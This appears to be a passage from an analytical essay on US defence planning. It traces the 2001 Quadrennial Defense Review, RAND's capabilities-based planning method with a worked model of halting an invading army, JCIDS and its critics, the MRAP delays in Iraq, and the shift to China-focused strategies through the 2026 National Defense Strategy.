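The Department of Defense's own accounts differ in the same way. In the foreword, the department maintained that the attacks "confirm" the review's planning principles, including its emphasis on surprise and homeland defence. But in the chapter on transformation, it cited the means used on 11 September as an example of those that "may be a surprise". In *Quadrennial Review Shifts Transformation to High Gear* (Garamone, 2001), an official said in October that it was not surprising the attackers had used a method that conventional forces were not designed to stop. The same official came close to abandoning the premise by saying that it was possible to imagine how danger might come, but not always clear "in what manner the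 threats would materialize".

What planners can do depends on how specifically a threat is described. "Terrorism" is enough to justify training police and fire crews, which the review called for more of, but it would not have led anyone to strengthen cockpit doors or tell flight crews to stop cooperating with hijackers. Those decisions did not belong to the Pentagon in any case, and the Department of Defense acknowledged that it could not have sole responsibility for homeland security. Even after the attacks, it defined its own task as protecting the country against attacks "emanating from outside U.S. borders", although the four aircraft in the plot, which came from abroad, had taken off from Boston, Newark and Washington.

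Rumsfeld's deadbolt has the same weakness. The hijackers did not pick a lock. They bought tickets and boarded with the other passengers.

The attackers relied on means that had existed for decades, namely airliners, knives and people willing to die for a cause. Their moves surprised people, particularly the decision to use the aircraft itself as the weapon. The United States already knew a good deal about the enemy. American prosecutors had indicted al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in 1998 over the bombing of two embassies in East Africa. The government had a better idea of who would attack than of how, the reverse of what the review assumed.

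Rumsfeld's testimony can fairly be read as applying the review's argument to enemies "decades from now" and leaving near-term threats such as al-Qaeda to threat-based planning. One attack also cannot settle how often planners will anticipate an enemy's means. But the longer horizon makes the premise harder to believe. If planners did not foresee what a known enemy would do within three months with familiar tools, they had little reason to be confident about what an unknown enemy would do with the tools of 2020.

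The premise is more reliable for large weapons programmes, because missiles, submarines and satellite jammers take years to build and their designs limit what an enemy can do with them. It is less reliable where an attacker can turn ordinary things into weapons, because a defender can list those things and still know little about how someone will combine them.

Rumsfeld did not rely entirely on the list. He wrote in the foreword that adapting to surprise "quickly and decisively" must be a condition of planning. The review also included measures that could help against attacks that were not on the list, such as better intelligence and a strategic reserve. The Department of Defense ordered a major joint exercise at least every other year and said it would consider creating a permanent opposing force for the services to train against. Such an exercise can show how well commanders adapt to surprise,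 provided the people playing the enemy are free to do things the planners did not expect.

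## RAND's method for planning without a single enemy

The 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review described capabilities-based planning in broad terms, and people disagreed about how to carry it out. In April 2002 Davis published a method for doing it, written for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. An analyst lists many possible wars, picks out a few difficult missions, and works out what each mission depends on. The analyst then tests possible forces under a wide range of conditions, and senior officials choose among them within a budget.

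Davis defines capabilities-based planning in terms of uncertainty and budgets, without mentioning threats. He objected to point scenarios, but he still thought planners had to study threats. Nobody, he writes, seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year as general insurance in case some threat turns up somewhere.

He also disputed the common claim that the Pentagon planned for the worst case. A scenario that is hard in one way is often easy in another. For example, an enemy preparing a very large army gives warning, so American forces have time to get ready. A scenario set near well-stocked bases doesn't test whether American forces could fight without them.

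Davis's alternative comes from engineering. The designer of an airliner doesn't know which routes it will fly, whereas the architect of a house knows where it will stand. Aircraft designers therefore work with an envelope of performance, the range of conditions the aircraft has to handle. They still find scenarios useful. For example, a helicopter designer who has read about operations in mountains and deserts is more likely to remember that dust erodes rotor blades.

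### From fifteen wars to seven missions

Davis's own list has fifteen scenarios for forces the United States might send abroad. It begins with the familiar Iraqi and North Korean invasions and includes a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, an intervention in the "next Kosovo" and attacks on drug lords in Latin America. Each entry is little more than a name. He says such a list is "not very useful analytically except for broadening the imagination".

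He draws seven "operational challenges" from the list, each a mission a future commander might have to carry out. They include halting an invading army quickly, destroying vehicles that carry missiles with mass-casualty warheads, stopping the killing in a small conflict, and counter-attacking without a long build-up. Several contain the word "early" or "immediate", because the same operation might not be difficult at a slower pace.

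Davis insists on missions because they describe what forces can achieve. Ships and communications bandwidth are only inputs, and a service can acquire plenty of both and still be unable to stop an invasion.

Davis meant his seven challenges to cover only the important things that the services would neglect without pressure from above. He thought it would be silly for the Secretary of Defense to spend time urging the Air Force to win control of the air, since the Air Force would do that anyway. This keeps the list short, but someone has to judge correctly what the services will do unprompted, and Davis accepted that other analysts might draw up a somewhat different list.

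### What a mission depends on

To halt an invading army soon after it crosses a border, American forces must deploy with their supplies, establish command and surveillance, get past the enemy's air defences, and attack the moving columns. If any of these fails, the mission fails. Davis's diagram of these components shows what has to go right. He compares it to an upside-down fault tree, a diagram nuclear engineers use to trace which failures could cause an accident.

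Further down the tree, forces can destroy the air defences, send stealth aircraft through them, or fire from beyond their range. Davis leaves the choice open because earlier attempts to manage the services through numerical targets had often prescribed the solution in too much detail.

The tree also helps planners decide what to measure. One possible measure is how long a joint headquarters needs after a warning before it can direct forces from all the services well. Davis reports that the limits on this were mostly organisation and readiness to work together, which a planner who only counted aircraft would have missed.

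### Testing many combinations

Each named war could happen in a great many ways. Davis sorts the uncertainties into six groups:

- how the war began, who is allied with whom, and how much warning there was
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces fight
- terrain and weather
- other assumptions in the model, such as how fast units move

Together these make up the scenario space. He suggests treating the standard of success as a seventh group, because a force that can eventually halt an invasion may not be able to halt it early.

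Analysts search this space with exploratory analysis, which *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"* (Davis, Bigelow and McEver, 1999) distinguishes from ordinary sensitivity analysis. In sensitivity analysis, analysts usually start from one baseline and change one assumption at a time. In exploratory analysis, they change several together, which can reveal, for example, that a defence able to survive either a short warning or a fast enemy would collapse if it faced both.

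Five inputs with two values each combine into 32 cases, but twelve inputs with five values each give about 244 million, so analysts need simple models that run fast. Davis and Carrillo (1997) ran many tens of thousands of cases on a spreadsheet in *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"*. RAND's *EXHALT* is a later model of the same problem for personal computers.

Davis and Bigelow (1998), in *Experiments in Multiresolution Modeling (MRM)*, wanted analysts to use simple and detailed models together and to correct each with the other. They called the idea that truth resides in detailed models "simply wrong". Most detailed models of the time followed a script, so the simulated commanders kept to the same plan whatever happened. A real air commander who was losing many aircraft would switch to other targets or wait until the air defences were weaker.

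Analysts can also give each uncertain input a probability distribution and draw values at random. Davis and colleagues show 500 such trials in which an invading army advanced 361 kilometres on average before it stopped. The results varied so widely that the army would often have overrun small ground units landed just beyond that distance, though a commander who saw only the average might think they would be safe there.

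The result is a description of where a force does well, where it does badly and where the outcome is in doubt. Almost any force will be adequate in some cases. In later work on the method, RAND researchers looked for a "spanning set", a small group of test cases that together stress all the important factors.

### Halting an army within 100 kilometres

Davis's main worked example is an armoured invasion that American forces try to stop with aircraft and missiles. He sets an illustrative goal of halting it within 100 kilometres, roughly the depth of Kuwait. The results come from *Measuring interdiction capabilities in the presence of anti-access strategies* (Davis, McEver and Wilson, 2002), a study for the Air Force.

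The army advances V kilometres a day and stops once it has lost Z armoured vehicles. American attacks begin after a delay of d days, the time needed to suppress or evade the air defences. The United States starts with S "shooters" in the region, each equivalent to one F-16 fighter. Another R arrive each day, and each shooter destroys k vehicles a day once attacks begin.

These inputs are enough to reconstruct a simple version of the calculation, although the RAND models contain more detail. After t days there are S + Rt shooters. Adding up what they destroy between day d and day T, when the army stops, gives:

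k[S(T − d) + R(T² − d²)/2] = Z

The army has then travelled VT kilometres.

In Davis's favourable case, the army moves at 35 kilometres a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. The defender has 100 shooters at the start, and 12 more arrive each day. Each shooter destroys four vehicles a day, so stopping the army takes 250 shooter-days of attack. The attacks begin after a one-day delay. An average of 118 shooters attack on the second day and 130 on the third, which makes 248 shooter-days. The army stops just after the end of the third day, about 105 kilometres from where it started.

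The table gives results from the formula for this case and some others, always with 12 new shooters a day.

| Speed (km/day) | Vehicles to destroy | Delay (days) | Shooters at start | Kills per shooter per day | Halt distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 4 | 105 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 4 | 75 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 8 | 55 |
| 35 | 3,000 | 1 | 100 | 4 | 218 |
| 35 | 3,000 | 1 | 200 | 8 | 94 |
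| 70 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 4 | 211 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 8 | 111 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 4 | 227 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 8 | 192 |
| 70 | 3,000 | 5 | 100 | 4 | 635 |

The reconstruction agrees fairly well with Davis's chart and his account of it. He says the favourable case meets the 100-kilometre goal, while in the formula it misses by 5 kilometres. His chart's scale runs to 700 kilometres, which leaves room for the formula's worst case of 635. He also concludes that a fast enemy or a long delay rules the goal out. In the formula, even the strongest American force on the chart misses the goal if the army moves at 70 kilometres a day or the delay lasts five days.

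The chart covers 32 combinations of the five inputs that Davis varies. Only four combinations meet the goal by the formula, or five if the near miss counts. Davis calls the goal feasible but challenging.

Later reinforcements make less difference than the shooters already in place, because an early halt depends mainly on what is there when the fighting starts. In the favourable case, doubling the initial number of shooters cuts the distance from 105 to 75 kilometres, but doubling the daily arrivals cuts it only to about 95. Davis and colleagues found the same pattern in their earlier runs.

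### The cost of waiting

The army advances without losses until the delay ends, so the halt distance can never be less than Vd. At 35 kilometres a day, a five-day delay lets the army advance 175 kilometres however much firepower the defender has. Doubling both the number of shooters and their kills in that case reduces the halt distance only from 227 kilometres to 192.

The 100-kilometre goal requires a delay of less than three days against an army moving at 35 kilometres a day, and less than a day and a half against one moving at 70. The higher speed was a common planning assumption. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Hit, Win* describes a base case in which the leading forces advance about 70 kilometres a day.

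To lower the floor, the defender has to slow the army or shorten the delay. Davis suggests bombing bridges and other choke points early to slow the army. Allied ground troops could also help. To shorten the delay, the defender can suppress the air defences faster or use weapons that can strike before the defences are suppressed, such as stealth aircraft and long-range missiles.

Weapons of that kind can stop the army short of the floor, because the formula assumes that nobody attacks during the delay. In one earlier display, Davis and colleagues assumed that aircraft were half as effective while the air defences were still working, and helicopters three-quarters as effective. If all 100 shooters in the five-day case could fight at half effectiveness from the start, along with those arriving later, they would stop the army after about 141 kilometres, compared with the 175 kilometres it would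 otherwise cover before anyone attacked it.

Air defences are also only one cause of delay. Davis and his colleagues treat the wait as whichever is longer, the time needed to suppress air defences or the time the command staff needs to become competent. If a new headquarters takes five days to learn to direct hundreds of attacks on moving columns, the wait is still five days even if the air defences are suppressed in one. This is why Davis repeatedly raised the idea of a permanent joint headquarters, which costs far less than a fleet of aircraft.

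In the table, tripling the number of vehicles that must be destroyed does about as much harm as doubling the enemy's speed. But a stronger American force can still stop the larger army within 94 kilometres, while it misses the goal against the faster one. Planners who prepare for a bounding threat by adding tanks to the enemy's side could therefore build a force that stops every army in their tests but fails against a smaller, faster one.

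How much of an army must be destroyed to stop it also depends on its morale. Davis notes that a five-division army with about 5,000 armoured vehicles might stop after losing 20 per cent of them if its soldiers are poorly motivated. In the base case of *Find, Hit, Win*, each unit advances until it has lost about 70 per cent, which for Davis's army would mean destroying 3,500 vehicles instead of 1,000. Davis and colleagues thought that studies often exaggerated enemy determination, and they called such excessive caution bad analysis. It can make a useful plan look hopeless, and planners may then reject weapons that would work against a more realistic enemy.

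### Choosing within a budget

Even with a perfect map of the scenario space, the Secretary of Defense wouldn't know how much to spend on halting armies, as opposed to fighting terrorists or paying soldiers more. Davis says there is no rigorous way to decide this. Officials also can't simply multiply the probability of each war by the harm it would do, because some wars are improbable only because the United States is ready for them.

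He suggests a scorecard as an aid to judgement. Each possible purchase gets scores out of ten for its usefulness in two classes of conflict and for its effects on the strain on forces and on allies and possible enemies. The existing force scores five in every column. Officials weight the columns and compare each purchase's total with its extra cost.

In an example with numbers Davis made up, a package of small smart bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters both score 6.2, but the bombs cost $50 million and the squadron $600 million. A package of command and surveillance equipment scores higher, at 7.0, but costs $2 billion and comes last in value for money.

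His arithmetic has a small flaw. He wants to find the best use of the next dollar, but he divides each option's whole score by its cost, and that score includes five points the existing force would earn anyway. Dividing only the improvement by the cost doesn't change his ranking, but it leaves a permanent joint headquarters and extra support for independent brigades almost tied. Giving all four columns equal weight then puts the brigade support ahead of the headquarters, though the bombs stay first with either weighting.

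Davis was looking for options like the bombs, which still rank near the top when the assumptions change. He recommended repeating the exercise from about three respectable points of view. For example, one official might worry most about readiness for the next crisis, while another might accept a somewhat smaller force in exchange for more advanced weapons. If a cheap measure does well under all of these views, even people who prefer something else may find it "embarrassing" not to fund it. He thought this helped make the case for dull items such as spare parts for transport aircraft, which often had no strong advocate in any one service.

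### What planners still have to know

The method doesn't require planners to know the enemy, but they still need to know the type of attack. The formula for halting an army applies to vehicles moving along roads towards a known objective. Varying its inputs can represent invasions of different speeds and sizes, but not a hijacking. An analyst would first have to think of a hijacking, then use a different model for it.

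Davis cites war games from the early 1990s that included attacks on the United States, and notes that the published account said very little about those attacks. He adds that anticipating such attacks "could not head off September 11".

Even for a known type of attack, planners need the right variables. The usual model of an invasion assumed that the army moved at a steady rate all day and night. Davis and his colleagues realised that it might move in short dashes and hide in between. A unit that drives at 30 kilometres an hour needs only two hours to cover 60 kilometres. If the defender had scheduled its flights in advance, most would arrive when there was nothing on the road to hit. If this cut each shooter's kills to a tenth in the favourable case, the army would halt at about 494 kilometres instead of 105, according to the formula.

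They were unsure whether a second-rate army could manage such dashes, and expected the problem to be less severe in open desert. The defender could respond by keeping aircraft in the air, ready to attack when vehicles appeared, and the enemy might then respond in turn. A single number for kills per day leaves out these responses, and a range of four to eight doesn't help if the true figure is below one.

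A more detailed simulation produced further surprises when RAND researchers moved the invasion from desert to a mixture of woods and open ground. Most people had expected long-range weapons to lose perhaps half their effectiveness there. Trees hid much of the road, and the attacker used minor roads and moved in small groups a kilometre or more apart, so a missile aimed at a clearing could arrive when it was empty. Some vehicles crossed a clearing and were back under the trees before the weapon completed its final approach. In some cases, firing more weapons added less and less, because they also homed in on vehicles that were already wrecked.

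Davis and colleagues admitted that analysts using simpler models had recognised little of this beforehand. An exploratory analysis could have included a much lower kill rate from the start, but nobody had seen a reason to do so. The range that analysts consider plausible depends on which enemy moves they have already imagined.

An intelligent enemy also chooses its moves after considering the defence. A force that succeeds in 28 of 32 cases doesn't necessarily have a seven-in-eight chance of success, because an enemy that can bring about one of the other four has good reason to do so. Davis included enemy strategies such as deception and threats against countries that host American bases, and he wanted human war games alongside the calculations because people are better at representing what other people will do. But the maps don't show which scenarios an enemy can bring about or would prefer.

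Davis proposes preparing for what planners fail to foresee by building forces from parts that commanders can quickly recombine. These parts include units, their equipment, the operations they practise, and their plans for carrying them out. Commanders also need to be able to improvise. During the Gulf War, for instance, the American military set up Desert Express, an overnight delivery service for critical spare parts.

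This takes time and practice, though nobody has to predict the attack. When NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999, commanders and officials argued until the end about which forces to use and whether attack helicopters would help. Davis thought the United States and NATO "would probably have flunked the test" if they had needed to assemble a force quickly.

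## How the Pentagon applied the idea, and its critics

In 2003 Rumsfeld asked Pete Aldridge, who left his post as the Pentagon's head of acquisition that year, to study how the department decided what to buy. Davis had shown how analysts could test forces against many possible wars, but the services still drew up their own lists of weapons and defended them in the annual budget negotiations. Aldridge's team reported in January 2004 and proposed organising decisions about what to buy around capabilities. In response, the department rewrote much of its planning and budgeting process.

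### JCIDS and the shared scenarios

The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) began in June 2003. A sponsor, usually one of the services, started with a mission and listed the tasks it involved. The sponsor then judged how well existing forces could do those tasks and described any shortfall, or "capability gap", in an Initial Capabilities Document. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers from all the services, decided whether the gap was real and worth closing.

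The sponsor should choose a weapon only after that. The Army, for instance, would start by reporting that its units couldn't stop an armoured column at night beyond a certain distance, rather than by asking for a better tank as before. The answer might be a tank, a missile or more training.

The Secretary's office and the military's Joint Staff also set up the Analytic Agenda, a shared collection of scenarios and supporting data. Without it, a service could pick the war that made its own programme look essential. If the Air Force studied a war with many airfields near the front and the Navy studied one with none, both analyses might be correct, but nobody could use them to choose between a fighter wing and a carrier. With shared scenarios, officials could argue about what the results meant for the budget.

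Later in the decade the department sorted everything its forces could do into joint capability areas and appointed managers for portfolios of these areas. According to *Codified, But Will They Last?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Deputy Secretary Gordon England signed a directive in September 2008 that made the managers official. Senior civilians and the unified commands, which direct forces from all the services, would lead the portfolios.

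### What counts as a capability

Michael Fitzsimmons, a defence analyst in Washington, wrote in 2007 that the Pentagon had a great many definitions of capabilities-based planning. Part of the trouble was that people used the word "capability" for an objective (taking a hill), the method of achieving it (fire and manoeuvre) and the unit that carries it out (an infantry company). One office might therefore report a capability shortage because it couldn't win a certain kind of battle, and another because it wanted more companies.

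In the summer of 2004 the department tried to settle the matter by defining a capability as "the ability to achieve a desired effect" to specified standards and under specified conditions, through combinations of means and ways to perform a set of tasks. Fitzsimmons called this "the lexicographical equivalent of destroying a village to save it", an allusion to a notorious remark from the Vietnam War. The definition includes the objective, the tasks and the means, so it doesn't help anyone decide which of them to count.

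The words about standards and conditions are more useful than he acknowledged. Because of them, a planner who claims that a force can halt an invasion also has to say how soon and against what kind of enemy, which is what Davis wanted.

### Fitzsimmons's principles and obstacles

Fitzsimmons thought the approach was worth keeping. He reduced it to four principles:

- Prepare forces for a wider range of missions.
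- Put the needs of the forces as a whole ahead of each service's own view.
- Judge strategic choices by how much they reduce the risk to the country.
- Look beyond new equipment to training, doctrine, organisation and people.

The department had made the most progress on the first. But Fitzsimmons doubted that uncertainty was the best argument for it. After 2001, many people in Washington expected a long struggle against terrorists and Islamic radicals, so the United States might face more kinds of known threat than it had in the Cold War. Planners would need to study a variety of missions whether the threats were uncertain or known but more varied.

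He considered the department's handling of risk immature. Analysts can compare two fighters by range, payload and the chance that a shot kills its target, but those measures don't help a Secretary who must choose between homeland defence and a major war abroad. The 2001 review had named four kinds of risk but provided no common scale for measuring them.

Some of the confusion arose because many people believed that capabilities-based planning had replaced threat-based planning. Fitzsimmons called this "simply false", because planners still needed specific threats to work out force requirements. Others thought they were no longer allowed to talk about particular programmes, but planners can't assess a capability without considering the actual aircraft, crews and training that provide it.

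One harder obstacle was that many military assets serve several missions, which makes it difficult to say what any one mission costs. Fitzsimmons's example is the Predator, a drone used for both surveillance and strikes. Suppose a drone costs $20 million and divides its time equally between the two. Planners might charge $10 million to each mission. If they then cancel the surveillance work as poor value, they save almost nothing on the purchase, because the strike mission still needs a whole aircraft. Davis's scorecard avoids this problem by scoring a purchase on all its uses at once, but the problem returns when different managers run the surveillance and strike portfolios.

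The approach also requires a lot of analysis, because planners need more scenarios, more variation within each scenario and more alternatives to compare. Most of the department's models simulated two armies wearing each other down, so they were of little use for studying spies, propaganda or guerrillas. Fitzsimmons wanted more investment in analysis but expected that leaders might still have to decide with less confidence than they would like.

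He also saw a conflict between time horizons. Planners at headquarters can consider many possible forces for the 2020s, while a commander in the Pacific has to be ready this year with the forces already there.

Fitzsimmons thought the most serious obstacle was that the services controlled the money. The President and the Secretary set strategy and the regional commanders fight, but the services write the budgets and employ most of the analysts. Only the Secretary can settle a budget dispute between the services, and a Secretary has limited time and political capital. Officers on the Joint Staff are badly placed to settle these disputes because their promotion depends on their own service. Fitzsimmons noted that each service's share of the budget had barely changed in decades, despite very different wars and levels of spending.

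JCIDS did little to change this. GAO auditors found in 2008 that the services had sponsored almost 70 per cent of the proposals for new capabilities, with little involvement from the regional commanders. The oversight council had approved nearly all of the proposals. Its members were the services' second-ranking officers, who had an incentive not to reject one another's requests.

The services know their own kind of warfare better than a central staff does, and competition between them can produce new ideas, so there is a case for leaving them in charge. Fitzsimmons accepted this. He proposed only that the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issue one short statement of what they meant by capabilities-based planning, which nobody had yet done.

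### An enemy without a country

Michael Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel, thought the idea itself was wrong. In a 2015 essay for USNI News, he complained that planners now prepared for an adversary with no geography, culture, alliances, objectives or weaknesses. He said they compared its weapons with American ones as if the two sides would meet on "a flat, featureless Earth". He contrasted this with AirLand Battle, a doctrine for fighting a known army in a known place.

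His main example is a short-range stealth fighter. It would have been a good purchase against the Soviet Union in Europe, because NATO had many airfields there, hardened against attack. The western Pacific has few bases, and the distances are enormous. Pietrucha considered Okinawa the only viable base for short-range fighters in a war with China, and Chinese missiles could destroy it. For that region, he ranked stealth a distant third behind range and payload, and preferred bombers.

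The distances support him. Okinawa is about 630 kilometres from Taipei. The large American bases in mainland Japan and South Korea are roughly 1,300 kilometres away or more, and Guam, the nearest large base on American territory, is about 2,700. An F-35A, the Air Force's current short-range stealth fighter, can fly out about 1,100 kilometres and return without refuelling. From Guam it would need tanker aircraft, which aren't stealthy, for most of the trip.

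But capabilities-based planning didn't necessarily cause the mistake. Terrain and access to bases are among the uncertainties Davis told analysts to vary, and the 2001 review noted the distances and scarce bases of East Asia. The Pentagon also started the programme that became the F-35 before it adopted the policy, in the 1990s, when it was planning for Iraq and North Korea. It chose Lockheed Martin to build the fighter in October 2001, less than a month after the review. Pietrucha's example shows that planners need to consider where they might fight, which they can do without settling on a single enemy.

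He also lists adversaries that the policy failed to deter, from al-Qaeda and the Taliban to Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea. This is weak evidence because he has no comparable period in which the United States planned differently against the same adversaries. His argument about surprise is better. An enemy looking for a weakness to strike will seek one specific to its opponent and its own position, and planners who study a generic enemy are less likely to spot it.

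Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense, suspected the Pentagon's motives. Pietrucha quotes her as saying that capabilities-based planning meant officials no longer knew who the enemy was but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway". A change in one enemy can't show that a weapon has become unnecessary if the weapon was never justified by a particular enemy.

The department started several of its largest programmes under the older method, which weakens Burke's criticism. The Air Force conceived the F-22 fighter in the 1980s to defeat Soviet aircraft, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, the fighter's supporters found other reasons to buy it. Davis's method could favour cheap purchases, as his example of small smart bombs did. Burke's criticism applies more to how people used the policy than to the method itself. A vague account of future enemies helped expensive programmes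 survive, even though it hadn't created them.

Kathleen Hicks, who became deputy secretary of defense in 2021, argued that the choice between threat-based and capabilities-based planning was a false debate. Her essay, *Bad Idea*, was published on 4 December 2017 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. She wrote that threat assessment is essential to both approaches, which differ only in the range of threats they examine. She knew of nobody who still wanted to prepare for only one or two specific attacks.

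Hicks blamed an "extraordinarily poor description" in the 2001 review for much of the confusion. She thought nobody could now rescue the term, because "if you need to keep explaining, you've probably already lost". She wanted people to debate instead how to divide money between known shortages and needs that a wider set of scenarios might reveal.

She is right about the definitions, but she doesn't fully answer Pietrucha's complaint. He wanted planners to know an enemy well, including its politics, habits and geography. Analysts are short of time and suitable models, as Fitzsimmons had already warned, so a department that examines twenty threats will usually know each of them less well than a department that examines two. The Army spent thirteen years getting its doctrine for one enemy about right.

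Hicks partly answers this by asking planners to vary an enemy's strategies and tactics as well as its identity. She warns that people can correctly choose to study Russia or China and still be short-sighted about how that country will fight.

### Roadside bombs and armoured vehicles

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq tested both approaches. The United States quickly removed the governments of both countries, but then lacked much of what it needed to fight insurgents. The Army had too few soldiers to rotate units comfortably, and in April 2007 it extended tours from twelve months to fifteen. Commanders wanted more surveillance drones than the Air Force could supply. The Army and Marine Corps didn't publish a full new counterinsurgency manual until December 2006, more than three and a half years after the invasion of Iraq.

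The clearest case is the roadside bomb. In the summer of 2003, insurgents in Iraq began using large numbers of homemade bombs, often made from old artillery shells. These became the largest cause of American combat deaths there. Most troops travelled in Humvees, light vehicles that the Army had designed to be used behind a front line. Commanders asked for a few hundred armoured Humvees in 2003, but by September 2004 they wanted more than 8,000.

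That December a soldier in Kuwait asked Rumsfeld why troops had to search rubbish dumps for scrap metal to bolt onto their vehicles. Rumsfeld replied that "you go to war with the army you have".

Door armour helped against roadside bombs, but a Humvee's flat underside takes the full force of an explosion beneath it. Engineers in Rhodesia and South Africa had dealt with that danger in the 1970s by building vehicles high off the ground, with V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast outwards. In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq submitted an urgent request for 1,169 vehicles of this type, called mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs. Marine Corps leaders at home decided to send more armoured Humvees instead.

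Robert Gates replaced Rumsfeld in December 2006, and in May 2007 he made MRAPs the department's highest-priority purchase. That was more than two years after the Marines' request and just over four years after the invasion. Deliveries then went quickly, with about 1,500 MRAPs in Iraq by the end of 2007. The department eventually bought more than 27,000 for Iraq and Afghanistan, at a cost of over $40 billion.

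The big MRAPs suited Iraqi roads but were too heavy and top-heavy for much of Afghanistan. Once officials treated the problem as urgent, the department took about four months to field a lighter version, which it ordered in June 2009 and first delivered to Afghanistan that October.

The insurgents adapted too. They switched to wires and pressure plates when American forces jammed the radio signals that set off their bombs. When vehicles got thicker armour, they buried larger charges or used devices that fired a slug of metal through it. A planner who had foreseen in 2001 that enemies would use roadside bombs would still have had to follow these changes.

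Officers and writers who favoured the ground forces criticised Rumsfeld's approach at the time, saying he had neglected soldiers and marines and put advanced weapons for future wars first, according to a 2009 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, compared the Pentagon to the owner of a burning hilltop house who goes out to buy flood insurance.

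The magazine's editors replied that the older approach had left planners "so blinkered" that they missed one danger after another, including the Iraqi insurgency and the return of the Taliban. But both came after Rumsfeld had changed the policy. The editors can fairly say that most of the force was older than the policy, since an army can't replace its vehicles in two years, but that defence is much weaker for 2006 than for 2003. The magazine also belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and the Air Force stood to lose money if the Pentagon bought equipment for the wars then under way.

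The 2003 Iraq war is also evidence against Pietrucha's remedy. Iraq was about as specific an enemy as planners ever get, yet they didn't prepare properly for what Iraqis might do after their army had lost. Knowing the enemy's identity and geography helped with the invasion far more than with the occupation.

A wider range of scenarios would have been the better guide, because an analyst who varied the length of the war and the enemy's strategy would have come to consider a long guerrilla war fairly soon. This supports Davis and Hicks's case against a return to planning for one or two wars, but it doesn't show that their method would have put enough MRAPs in Iraq.

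The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2008 that the department had known for years before 2003 about the danger from mines and homemade bombs, and about vehicles that resisted them, but had neither set a requirement for such vehicles nor bought them. The planners had the information, but the services had other priorities, and the only person who could overrule them did not take an interest until 2007. Of all the criticisms, the evidence best supports Fitzsimmons's argument that a planning method changes little while someone else controls the money.

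### Gates turns to the wars at hand

In April 2009 Gates announced that he would end production of the F-22 at 187 aircraft. The aircraft had not yet flown a combat mission in Iraq or Afghanistan. He also cancelled the armoured vehicles in the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which he expected to cost more than $87 billion. Their designers had kept the vehicles light because they counted on sensors and networks to let crews find the enemy first. This design offered little protection against bombs buried under roads, and the programme had no role for the MRAPs the department had just bought.

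Gates wanted to plan for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations". Planners preparing the next Quadrennial Defense Review that year made heavy use of scenarios about specific countries. Gates planned to add some 20,000 soldiers to the Army, while the Air Force reduced its fighters and moved towards drones and propeller aircraft for smaller wars. The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial said these changes more or less explicitly abandoned Rumsfeld's policy.

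The editors worried that planners would concentrate on dangers they could count and neglect more distant ones. They noted that some parts of the force had always depended on broad capabilities. Transport aircraft have to carry loads to any war, and nuclear planners had avoided specific scenarios since the 1960s. The editors recommended mixing the two methods but didn't suggest how much of each to use.

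General James Mattis, who then led US Joint Forces Command, made a political argument for naming enemies. He thought the public might not pay for vague capabilities, and said that by moving away from threats, the military had perhaps "divorced ourselves from [public] support".

Gates's enemies were real, but the threats soon changed again. In its 2014 review, the Obama administration described Russia and China as potential partners as well as threats, and thought the danger from al-Qaeda in Iraq had shrunk. That year, Russia took Crimea, the Islamic State group advanced towards Baghdad, and China continued to press its claims at sea. The administration then put Russia first in a new ranking of threats, followed by China, North Korea, Iran and terrorism, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*.

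### China, Russia and one scenario

Mattis became Secretary of Defense in 2017. On 19 January 2018 he released the public summary of the first National Defense Strategy, which replaced the quadrennial reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, the strategy made competition between states the main concern of American security, ahead of terrorism, and described the American military advantage over China and Russia as eroding.

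Mattis also changed the standard for sizing the forces. The previous standard required the military to defeat one aggressor and hold off another. The new one required it to defeat a single major power while handling smaller tasks in other regions, as Brookings' *How to read the 2018 National Defense Strategy* explains. The Biden administration went further in 2022 and put China clearly ahead of Russia, calling China the "pacing threat", meaning the one American forces have to keep up with.

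An essay in War on the Rocks attributes the change to which enemies the United States faced. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the country had no powerful enemy, so it had little choice but to plan around capabilities. That is no longer true now that China is a rival. This explanation fits the dates, but it leaves open how much attention China should get at the expense of everything else.

Pete Hegseth, who became secretary of defense in January 2025, called China the "sole pacing threat" in secret guidance that March, according to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2025). Under the guidance, the department's "sole pacing scenario" would be to stop a sudden Chinese seizure of Taiwan while defending the United States itself. The department would plan for a major war only against China and "assume risk" elsewhere. Most of the released copy of the Department of Defense's *2025 Interim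 National Defense Strategic Guidance* (2025) is blacked out, including the details of the new force-planning standard, but the visible text shows that the guidance immediately replaced the 2022 strategy.

A war over Taiwan needn't be a point scenario, since analysts can still vary the warning time, the bases available and the Chinese plan of attack. It was already on Davis's list of fifteen possible wars in 2002. But Hegseth had let one enemy and one objective dominate decisions about forces, which is what Tagarev and Ivanova mean by threat-based planning. Starting with Taiwan also avoids Pietrucha's complaint, because planners then know how far away the bases are, and the guidance called for more submarines, bombers and unmanned ships.

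The current strategy, the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), came out on 23 January 2026. The Trump administration had by then renamed the Department of Defense, although the old name remains the legal one. The strategy puts defence of the homeland first, followed by deterring China, getting allies to do more, and rebuilding the arms industry. McBrien (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, reports that it has sections on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2015, Pietrucha wanted planners to study the same four countries.

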